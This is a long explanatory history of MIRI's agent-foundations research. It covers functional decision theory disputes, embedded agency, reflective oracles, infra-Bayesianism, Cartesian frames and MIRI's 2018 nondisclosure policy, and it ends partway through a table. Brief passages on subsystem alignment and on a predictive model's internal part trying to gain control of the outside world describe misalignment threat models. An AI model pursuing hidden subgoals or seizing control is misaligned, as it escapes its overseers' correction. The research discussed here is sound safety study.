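Soares's other paper takes its name from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus and hears that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had always had an appointment with him, and Death finds him there the next day. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, Death predicts perfectly, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000, because Death would find it in either city.

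A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of its choice. If it expects to stay in Damascus, it believes Death will be there, so fleeing looks better, but once it expects to flee, staying looks better. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, has the agent settle on a 50.05% chance of staying, where neither option seems preferable. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the agent, for $1, a coin that even Death cannot predict, which would give it a real 50% chance of survival. The CDT agent turns it down because it already calculates as though it had that chance. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". Schwarz answered in his report that most causal decision theorists do not accept that CDT gets such cases wrong.

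In March 2017, MIRI's *New paper* (2017) introduced a draft of "Cheating Death in Damascus" and identified Soares's co-author, Ben Levinstein, as a decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. The draft's abstract claimed that both EDT and CDT "face fatal counterexamples". MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and added that philosophers had once voted the journal second-best in their field. In the published version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares write only that both theories "face counterexamples". They still claim new counterexamples, including one in which the best act is causally dominated, meaning that CDT ranks another act above it whatever the agent believes about things outside the agent's control. They also still present FDT as solving the problems of both rivals.

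So academic philosophy did not shut FDT out. The published paper had a co-author trained in the field and made a slightly more modest claim about its rivals, which fits Schwarz's explanation that the other paper's main problem was presentation. The comparison can't prove this, since the two papers had different referees and the published one may have been better. Acceptance also doesn't mean that philosophers were persuaded. MacAskill, for example, wrote his critique after reading a revised draft of the published paper.

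### Renewed attacks and a theory of commitment

Defences of FDT kept appearing on LessWrong after 2019, including one in November 2021 that answered MacAskill point by point and another in August 2025 that blamed the criticisms on confusion about Newcomb's problem. A defender called Heighn had a long exchange with a critic. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, the critic imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT, and gangs who beat up followers of FDT. The critic argues that FDT agents do worse in such worlds but that this does not make FDT false, so how well a theory's followers do cannot settle whether it is correct.

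The demon case is a good argument against anyone who thinks winning is all that matters. But Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded such cases as unfair, because the demon rewards people for their theory, not their choices. The blackmailer and the bomb's predictor respond only to choices, so the demon case does not show whether success in those cases is evidence of rationality.

The dispute resumed on 29 June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger sympathetic to the LessWrong community. He reported that nearly all the analytic philosophers who share his sympathy complain that the community often makes philosophical mistakes, especially about decision theory. In the argument that followed, critics stressed how few academic decision theorists accept FDT, and defenders disputed who should count as an expert. Neither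 point is relevant to the bomb case, where the old disagreement became one about how to test a theory. Critics held that one clearly wrong answer refutes a theory, even in a bizarre case, while defenders argued that CDT gives the wrong answer in all the other trillion trillion cases, where its followers pay $100 for nothing.

Two constructive proposals followed within ten days. One, on 3 July, accepted that FDT has problems of definition and sketched a "pragmatic" variant designed to avoid them. It started from the idea that a predictor turns a decision into a game with another player, so the decision-maker has to ask how that player will respond to their strategy.

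The other proposal, on 8 July, was to understand LessWrong's decision theories as "commitment theory", which tells an agent what to commit itself to. On this reading, much of the conflict with CDT disappears. Someone who can bind himself before the bomb's predictor runs her simulation should bind himself to take Left, and a causal decision theorist can agree, because the commitment helps to cause the prediction. In the list of later posts under MacAskill's critique, the commitment proposal has 61 points and the attack by Bentham's Bulldog has −13, which gives a rough idea of how LessWrong readers received the two sides that summer.

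But the hard case is the person who made no commitment and now sees the bomb. Under MacAskill's post in 2019, the commenter who knew UDT imagined such a person saying that it was rational for him to take Right, since he had not bound himself and cared only about himself. The commenter was not sure how to answer. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer was that if it is rational to commit to something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. Commitments need foresight and can use up resources, and an FDT agent gets the benefits without making any. A reader can accept that commitments are useful and still reject the step to acting as though one had made them. That step separates FDT from MacAskill's advice about what kind of person to become.

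Someone who wants a job, but knows he will want to steal once hired, would benefit from deciding beforehand to follow FDT if the employer can tell. One participant in the 2026 discussion asked why "decide to follow FDT" should count as an available act that binds him, when the example excludes other ways of binding himself. CDT already recommends that he bind himself if he can, and if he can't, he may stop following FDT once he has the job.

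No version of the theory yet had an account of impossible suppositions. A commenter on *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* reported second-hand that people at MIRI were fairly confident the right theory belongs to the same family as FDT, but regarded FDT itself as one formalisation with known faults. The commenter therefore thought it would be dangerous to instruct Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to follow FDT specifically, and safer to explain what a good decision theory ought to achieve.

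## Embedded agency and the theories that followed it, 2018-2026

FDT has no account of how an agent should reason about acts it will not take. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) trace this problem and three others to a single source: a real agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same parts, and can reason about itself. They released the work as a hand-drawn series of posts and as plain text, added a paper version in early 2019, and expanded all the versions in August 2020.

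### An agent outside its world and one inside it

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game that he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her choice is part of that world, and she is too small to hold a full model of it.

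The exact version of Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI sends out actions and receives observations and rewards. It considers every program *q* that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its actions so far, and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI picks the action *a* with the highest value of

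Σ over programs *q* of 2^−ℓ(*q*) × (total future reward from *q* after *a*),

on the assumption that it will choose its later actions in the same way.

AIXI considers only computable worlds and is itself uncomputable, so it cannot find itself, or another AIXI, among them. Demski and Garrabrant use it as a foil, but they also admire it. They want to understand Emmy, their example of an agent that is part of its environment, as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, their example of an agent outside its environment.

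Others had drawn this contrast before. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied embedded agents in 2011 and 2012, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has a chapter on the subject. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach defines intelligence from the standpoint of a superintelligent designer who picks an agent from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures every difficulty of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory.

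### Four problems

The problem of decision theory is what it means for Emmy to choose. If she knows her own code well enough to be certain that she will not take the $10 note, the probability that she takes it is 0, and calculating what she should expect from taking it means dividing 0 by 0. A little uncertainty does not solve this problem. A robot might always turn left because it predicts that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would also do many other harmful things. That prediction is correct, but it is a terrible reason for always turning left.

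A card game shows that observations raise a similar question. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his honest probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is Low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. Updateless decision theory recommends hiding the card, as it recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. But it requires an earlier self who could foresee every situation, and Emmy is too small for that.

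This leads to the problem of embedded world-models. Bayesian learners start with a list of hypotheses, and most guarantees about them assume that the truth is on the list. If it isn't, their beliefs may never settle. Suppose that a coin is fair, but a learner considers only two hypotheses, a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are 20 ahead, the odds favour 60% by more than 3,000 to 1, and when tails are 20 ahead, they favour 40% by just as much. Both will happen again and again, though both hypotheses are false. Sometimes no accurate model is possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the route of an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build something different.

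Robust delegation is the problem of creating a successor, or growing into one, that is more capable but keeps the original goals. The Löbian obstacle is one part of it. Another is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that correlates with a goal tends to stop doing so once someone optimises for it. A coach who picks players by height alone will be disappointed, because height only partly predicts skill. A measure can also correlate with a goal without causing it, so changing the measure may not help, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Strong optimisation can also lead to extreme cases where the correlation no longer holds, and an adversary can manipulate the measure.

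Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" offers some protection against the extreme cases. It chooses at random from the top fraction *f* of a set of actions that people trust on the whole. If the measure is wrong by at most *c* on average over the trusted actions, the measure overrates the chosen ones by at most *c*/*f* on average, because at worst all the error is in the top fraction. With an average error of 0.1 points, choosing from the top 10% limits the average overestimate to 1 point, and choosing from the top 1% limits it to 10. But someone has to supply the trusted actions and estimate the error. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

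The last problem, subsystem alignment, concerns an agent's parts. A machine that builds houses might create a subprogram whose only goal is to build stairs, and the two could work against each other. This can also happen by accident, when a search for good solutions finds one that pursues a goal of its own. For example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. Testing gives limited reassurance. Suppose a program should print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of the length. So no computable formula can give a testing period long enough for every program.

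### How readers used and criticised the posts

Much of this material came from forums. The paper's bibliography includes two posts from the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum and ten from LessWrong, including Nesov's on counterfactual mugging and Dai's on updateless decision theory. The card game comes from Garrabrant's 2018 LessWrong post. In the comments on *Embedded Agents*, the opening post, he called the series "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations". It covered mostly the same problems but let readers see them as one mystery.

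A reader asked Garrabrant what percentage of AI safety the subject covered. He declined to give a figure because people might take it for an official statement from the head of MIRI's agent foundations team. MIRI (2018) announced the complete series as its new core introduction to this research in the same newsletter that reported its decision to keep new results internal by default. The series gave the public a much better guide to the research questions, but the new policy meant that many of the results would not be published.

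Readers mostly praised the series as an explanation. One wrote that they felt they understood MIRI's research for the first time. Others tried to extend it. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* applies the four problems to defining what people want. *A Rephrasing Of and Footnote To An Embedded Agency Proposal* is a second attempt to solve the $10 problem, by someone who had decided that the first "wasn't particularly clear".

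The 2020 expansion also made two corrections to the original text, which had a formula the wrong way round and treated Bayesian estimates as "the end of the story" for cases like the basketball coach's. *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* explains that Demski dropped this claim because such estimates are often too hard to calculate and depend on the truth being among the hypotheses. The announcement does not credit a reader with either correction.

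One objection appeared in a journal paper, Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). It discusses whether a program that predicts human behaviour might contain a part with its own goals that tries to gain control of the outside world. Cohen and Hutter think this part would more likely believe that its actions affect only the computation around it, since that model is simpler and fits everything the part has seen. One might reply that a good model of the Earth already includes the computer running the part. They answer that such a model includes only the actions the part really takes, not the alternatives it is considering. They write that world-models "can and must have inputs and outputs", and that a better understanding of embeddedness would not change this.

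Cohen and Hutter are right that an agent needs some function from actions to results to compare actions. But the five-and-ten agent has such a function, and it gives $0 for taking the $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant ask which function is right and how an agent inside the world could find it. Cohen and Hutter also allow a model that predicts the agent's actions along with everything else, which the agent can use to calculate what would follow if it did *a*. This calculation divides by zero when the agent is already certain that it won't do *a*. Hutter evidently thinks embeddedness is worth studying, since he co-wrote three papers on it in the same year.

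### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

All three papers discuss reflective oracles, imaginary devices introduced in 2015 that can answer questions even about programs that consult them. Each question is whether a given machine *M*, which always outputs 0 or 1, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number *p*.

- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below *p*, the oracle answers no.
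- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A machine can be built to query the oracle about whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is above *p* = 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *y*, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − *y*. If 1 − *y* were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output 1. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *y* must be 1/2.

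The same reasoning solves a game called matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If both players ask the oracle what the other is more likely to do and act on the answer, both end up choosing at random with equal odds, though neither was told to randomise. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

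Reflective oracles gave researchers a way to work on an old problem in economics. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", which means roughly that no player rules out anything the others might really do. Large classes of strategies that meet this condition are hard to find. If players expect computable opponents, the best strategy against that whole range is generally not computable, so each player is wrong about the others. Economists had proved several impossibility results by 2005. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published what they called a formal solution, using reflective oracles, at a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

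Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the 2016 paper had not quite solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem. It dealt with players who do not know which game they are in, and who use Thompson sampling: they pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. Kalai and Lehrer's players always do what their beliefs recommend. The new paper defines the condition exactly. A class of strategies and games contains a grain of truth if two things hold for every player:

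1. Any event to which the player's beliefs give probability 0 also has probability 0 in the true environment, which consists of the game and the other players.
2. At least one strategy that is best according to those beliefs belongs to the class.

Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that satisfies this and contains every computable strategy. They prove that Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game, and that players using Thompson sampling do so in an unknown one. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can compute a series of approximations that approach the right value but cannot calculate how close they are.

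The referees in 2016 evidently missed the gap, and a full repair took nine years to appear. Its lead author, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo, was an outsider, but his coauthors include Leike and Taylor, two of the people whose work he was correcting.

### An assumption that nobody had tested

MIRI's researchers had combined AIXI with reflective oracles partly because they expected a simpler idea to fail. In that simpler version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, using the same weighting of programs for both. Wyeth and Hutter point out that people usually assumed this version would fail but hadn't proved it.

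Wyeth and Hutter considered a very easy environment, where each observation simply repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, all of them uncomputable, joint AIXI never learns the rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct observations falls towards 0. Part of the trouble is that some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is unknown whether this also holds for environments with randomness, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence itself, since Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions. The old assumption may still be right, but it has been only partly proved.

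Wyeth and Hutter call the version of AIXI with reflective oracles "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)". A program can approximate it in the limit, which nobody has shown for the original AIXI. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would approach self-improvement.

### Uptake at Google

In November 2025, a team mostly from Google, with Hutter as a co-author, published *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), a long paper that builds on both Demski and Garrabrant's work and reflective oracles. They call the oracles a "landmark mathematical construction". They want to understand how several learning agents can predict one another when each one's behaviour depends on the others' predictions.

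Their agents assign probabilities to whole "universes" that contain the agent, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's own choice can therefore be evidence about what similar agents will do. Take the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the FDT paper, and suppose that an agent thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *s*:

- cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *s*
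- defecting is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × *s*

The agent cooperates if *s* is above 0.5005. Unlike FairBot and PrudentBot, it does not need to read the other's source code.

Meulemans and colleagues also explain where such beliefs might come from. A program that describes a universe with two similar agents can use the same code for both, so it is shorter than a program for two unrelated agents. A reasoner that favours short programs will therefore expect some similarity from the start. If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with those of others.

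The word "subjective" matters because an agent can learn from experience what follows from the actions it takes, but may go on believing something false about an action it never tries, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agents also use evidential reasoning, so the old smoking objection to EDT still needs an answer. Even so, this is the most substantial use of MIRI's publicly available theory by an industrial laboratory.

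### Infra-Bayesianism

With reflective oracles, an agent's hypotheses can include the true world, but only because the agent has unlimited computing power. In 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors had gone to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, published a different approach with Alex Appel on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

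A hypothesis is a set *K* of probability distributions. The set is convex, so it also contains every weighted average of its members. The agent judges a policy π by the worst case,

value of π = minimum over P in *K* of E_P(U | π),

and chooses the policy with the highest value. Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A ticket that pays $10 on heads is then worth $3, and one that pays $10 on tails is worth $4. The two tickets together are worth $10, because one of them must win. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had given axioms for this way of choosing in 1989. Kosoy and Appel combined it with a theory of learning.

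The environment in which joint AIXI failed is easy to describe in these terms. The hypothesis "each observation repeats the last action" can include every possible distribution over the actions, so a strange sequence of actions does not count against it. Newcomb's problem requires the agent to suppose that the predictor could have predicted anything, but that a wrong prediction would earn the agent an unlimited reward. The worst case is then a correct prediction, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

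Updating is harder, because an agent that conditions every distribution on what it sees may abandon a plan it was right to make. Kosoy and Appel therefore pair each distribution *m* with a number *b*, and the agent minimises *m*(U) + *b*, where *m*(U) is the expected value under *m*. When the agent observes an event L, it restricts *m* to L and adds to *b* the value its plan would have produced outside L. Like an updateless agent, it still counts what its policy would have produced in situations it now knows are not real.

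Kosoy and Appel have continued to develop the theory, but few other researchers have worked on it. Wyeth and Hutter mention a later version, infra-Bayesian physicalism, only to say that it departs too far from AIXI for their purposes. In a LessWrong discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems that come with proofs of safety, one commenter doubted that caution of this kind would help much. To judge code, for example, the model would have to distinguish undiscovered security holes from harmless programs, or it could never allow any code to run. The commenter thought this would take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has. This is a serious objection to one use of infra-Bayesianism, but it does not affect the mathematics.

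### Cartesian frames

AIXI has a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he introduced in a series of posts in October 2020, let one draw the boundary in different places and compare the results. A frame over a set *W* of possible worlds consists of a set *A* of options for the agent, a set *E* of options for the environment, and a rule that gives a world *a* · *e* for each pair. Here is a small frame for a person with an umbrella:

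| Agent's option | It rains | It is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent can *ensure* a fact if it has an option that makes the fact true whatever the environment does. It *controls* a fact if it can ensure the fact and can also ensure its opposite. This agent controls whether it carries the umbrella. An agent *observes* a fact if, for any two options it has, it also has one that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when the fact is false. This agent observes whether it rains, but it would not if the last two rows were removed, because its choice could no longer depend on the weather.

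In Garrabrant's definition, what an agent can observe follows from which options it has, not from a separate observation channel. This implies that an agent never both observes and controls the same fact. If it did, it would have an option that makes the fact false whenever it is true and true whenever it is false, which is impossible.

Cartesian frames are mathematically the same as Chu spaces, which category theorists had studied since the 1970s, so Garrabrant could use much of the existing theory. He added the interpretation in terms of agents. In 2021 he wrote a paper on the frames with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, two philosophers at the University of California, Irvine. Wyeth and Hutter do not mention the frames in their review of earlier work on embedded agents, but they concentrate on relatives of AIXI.

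### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, from 2021, concerns time. Judea Pearl and others had shown how to infer some facts about cause and effect by checking which variables are independent of one another. But if there are only two variables and they are correlated, this method cannot show which came first. Garrabrant noticed that one can sometimes work out the order by considering new variables made from the old ones.

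Suppose someone sends single bits down a noisy line. Eighty percent of the bits are 0, and the line flips one bit in ten at random.

| Sent | Received | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 0 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% |

Someone who has only this table, without its column headings, can define a third variable, whether the two bits differ. This variable is independent of the left-hand bit, since the bits differ in 10% of cases whether that bit is 0 or 1. It is not independent of the right-hand bit, since they differ in about 3% of cases when that bit is 0 and 31% when it is 1.

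A *factored set* is a set of possible outcomes together with some variables, called factors, such that each combination of their values corresponds to exactly one outcome. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and X comes before Y if X's history is a proper subset of Y's. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

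Let S be the bit sent, R the bit received and D whether they differ. Any two of these determine the third. S and D are independent, so *h*(S) and *h*(D) do not overlap, assuming the independence is not a coincidence. R and D determine S, so every factor in *h*(S) is in *h*(R) or *h*(D). None are in *h*(D), so they are all in *h*(R). By the same argument, *h*(R) contains all of *h*(D). So *h*(R) contains all of *h*(S) as well as the factors in *h*(D), which means S came before R.

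The assumption about coincidence can fail. If the sender used 0 and 1 equally often, the received bit would be independent of the errors too, and the method would give contradictory answers. Pearl's methods need a similar assumption.

In 2024 Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four others, including academic researchers, extended the idea in a paper on "factored space models". They were interested in cases where one variable is an exact function of others. For example, an object's position in a picture is a function of the pixels. Ordinary causal graphs cannot always represent exact relationships like this faithfully.

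### Condensation and trust

Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation is about which concepts a reasoner should use to organise what it knows. Claude Shannon's information theory gives the smallest number of bits needed to store everything, but someone who keeps notes usually wants to look up one thing without reading the rest.

Suppose that two reports share one bit of information and each has one bit of its own. A single note could hold all three bits, but then anyone who wanted just one report would have to read all three. With a separate note for each report, reading one takes two bits but reading both takes four, because the shared bit appears twice. The best solution is three notes, one for the shared bit and one for each private bit. Reading one report then takes two bits and reading both takes three, which is the minimum in each case.

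In general, the notes describe variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and each note is labelled with the variables it helps to describe. Ideally, the notes needed for any group of variables contain no more information in total than the group itself. Eisenstat showed that when two people's notes on the same information come close enough to this ideal, each person can translate the other's notes into their own. This would help to explain how people who have learned separately can share concepts. John Wentworth had been publicly pursuing a similar goal in his work on natural abstractions, and Demski compared the two theories when he introduced condensation to LessWrong readers.

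Demski's own recent work returns to trust. In a 2023 post called "Meaning and Agency", he starts from a relation that he calls endorsement. A reasoner with probabilities P₁ endorses another's opinion about *x* if

P₁(*x* | P₂(*x*) = *p*) = *p*.

A reasoner endorses another agent's beliefs if, on learning that the agent gives *x* a probability of *p*, it adopts the same probability. Most people treat a good weather forecaster this way. A logical inductor treats its own later opinions in roughly the same way, but Demski's version applies between different agents. The reasoner does not need to know in advance what the other agent will think, so it can endorse someone who knows more than it does. Endorsing another agent's choices is harder, because the two may want different things.

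In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes a group at the research organisation Resolution whose projects include trust and legitimacy, better foundations for game theory, and concepts that build on condensation. Its members include Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat, so the people now extending these theories are largely those who invented them. Gillen still recommends "Embedded Agency" as the best way to understand most of the reasons for the work.

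## Nondisclosure at MIRI and what replaced it, 2017-2026

MIRI had just decided to keep most of its results private when Demski and Garrabrant published "Embedded Agency" there. It announced the policy in November 2018, but its researchers had worried for years about what their theories might help other people build.

### Earlier caution

Anna Salamon sat on MIRI's board and was president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that ran workshops with MIRI. MIRI's 2018 announcement included a passage in which she recalled that the institute "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. This seemed odd to her on its face, since the theory involved a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering. She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she considered a more extreme case.

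In 2009 Yudkowsky gave LessWrong readers other reasons for not explaining timeless decision theory, including his hope to turn it into a thesis. Whatever his motives, withholding it achieved little, because Dai posted the key idea that summer. The delay in releasing logical induction had a drawback, since it kept the result from Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers in 2016.

A reviewer who compared AI safety organisations for donors every year knew of at least one thing that MIRI had decided not to publish as early as 2010. As far as he knew, it had never become public, and he wondered whether people had forgotten it.

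Someone on LessWrong gave a different rationale for such decisions, arguing that no existing knowledge was dangerous yet, but that projects aiming for safe AI needed to build a long-term lead over the others and could not do so if they shared all their knowledge until it became dangerous. Another reader doubted that this could work, because he thought a group could hide a small trade secret but not a large body of knowledge that people still had to develop.

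### The rule

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside agent foundations, based on separate ideas by Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments that reduce their errors. Soares and his colleagues thought that systems trained this way would be too opaque to control, and they wanted an equally general method whose workings people could understand from the start. They also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and tried out alignment problems in software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical logic. MIRI believed it could now turn the work of good engineers into progress on its questions, having previously known how to use only what it called a "relatively atypical" breed of mathematician.

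MIRI used the announcement to recruit these engineers and to explain why it would not describe the work in much detail. It had recently made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most of what its researchers found would stay "internal-only" unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because MIRI expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

The policy applied to results from all of MIRI's programmes, which surprised the reviewer who wrote for donors. A year earlier he had understood that MIRI would do some secret research in addition to its existing programmes, and he had not expected those programmes to become mostly secret too.

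### The five reasons

The first reason was to save time. Soares thought that machines more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, that nobody knew how long there was to prevent it, and that some confusions could be cleared up only after others. Time spent explaining existing ideas would therefore delay new ones.

MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. Soares compared them to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why MIRI wrote them, so he doubted that outsiders were losing much by not seeing the unfinished work.

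The comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, because in Soares's own account Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shown his notes only to colleagues, one of them would have had to be able to do what Maxwell did.

A third consideration was focus, since researchers who expect an audience keep translating their thoughts into familiar language and preparing to defend them. Soares pointed out that many people had done early scientific work alone or far from others, and that startup founders often found secrecy helpful. MIRI did not count focus as a major reason on its own.

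Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the fear of speeding up AI. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so if a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. This makes a calculation more trustworthy, but never faster. A theory of safe AI that resembled interval arithmetic would be harmless, and MIRI would want everyone to have it. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it cannot recognise a cat in a photograph and one can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. Nobody could tell in advance which example a new insight would resemble, so MIRI preferred to wait, possibly for a very long time.

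This argument is much weaker if advanced AI is close, because new theory would then come too late to change how companies build it, and publishing would mainly affect safety. Soares accepted this, but said that MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time remained and that he did not want a policy that was safe only if advanced AI was close.

The last reason was that people think more freely when they know their ideas will stay private. Many of MIRI's researchers knew that an idea about safety might lead to one about building more powerful machines, and they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. If they considered only ideas that were certain to be fit to publish, they would also lose those that probably were. MIRI had tried retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing could be shared outside without a long and tedious approval process, and participants,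 including Soares, reported that their discussions ranged more widely. The new policy let researchers explore an idea and discuss it with colleagues before considering whether to make it public.

Only this last reason was supported by evidence from MIRI's own experience, and that evidence was the researchers' impressions. Their feeling freer does not show that they made more progress, and Soares did not claim that it did. He wrote that he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

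### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI itself listed five drawbacks of nondisclosure. It would have more trouble attracting and judging new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people. Researchers elsewhere would progress more slowly without its insights. It would receive less useful criticism from visitors and outside scientists. Donors would have less information when deciding whether to support it. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain friendships.

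MIRI expected these drawbacks to be "substantial" and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. It now had more money and saw less need to win people over to its cause, since other groups were doing that. It planned to work hard on recruitment, and it was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, since so few of them used its ideas. It expected to bear the other three drawbacks in full, including the loss of outside criticism such as the comments that had corrected the 2013 paper on probabilistic logic within days. Soares also acknowledged a loss for the few outsiders working on the same problems, and suggested that they get in touch or consider joining.

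Another drawback, which he mentioned in passing, was that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to spend time rediscovering it.

### What readers made of it

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong on 22 November and drew twelve comments. In the most popular one, Ben Pace supported the nondisclosure policy by quoting the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years of working alone as a young man had taught him to trust his own questions over those of his more gifted friends. Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for attracting people to the field, but sensible given that MIRI had said it was now interested only in research progress. David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing in public how to prevent an attack in case they give someone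 the idea. In his experience, having to keep what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

Others worried about people who were not yet in the field. Donald Hobson wrote that many of those who would make the important discoveries were probably still students, who prepared for the work and found out whether they were suited to it by reading what MIRI had published. He suggested putting rough notes online once someone understood an area well enough to be confident it was safe, because dedicated readers would study even scraps. A reader who was planning a dissertation on how to limit what an AI does agreed. He understood why MIRI had chosen nondisclosure, but he did not look forward to spending years working out insights it already had.

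Another reader described how NASA has three independent teams write the same software, so that the other two can outvote one team's mistake. He thought several safety teams with different approaches might catch one another's blind spots in the same way, if they could set their egos aside.

Two commenters addressed the research itself. One suggested that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" both for finding the highest value of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, which call for quite different algorithms. The other doubted the idea of a more transparent replacement for neural networks, arguing that any model that can recognise a cat has to be complicated, so a different kind of model could at best arrange the complexity in pieces that a person can follow. MIRI's researchers had answered objections to their drafts in 2013, but this time nobody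 answered. The critics also had few details to assess, because MIRI had told them what it hoped to build but not how.

### What stayed public

Agent foundations research continued, and MIRI still published some of it. At the start of 2018, Garrabrant, who led the research, recorded forecasts of how much progress MIRI would make in each area. MIRI later published these forecasts beside his assessment of the results it had made public. On his scale, 1 is limited progress, 2 is weak to modest and 3 is modest.

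| Area | Forecast | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
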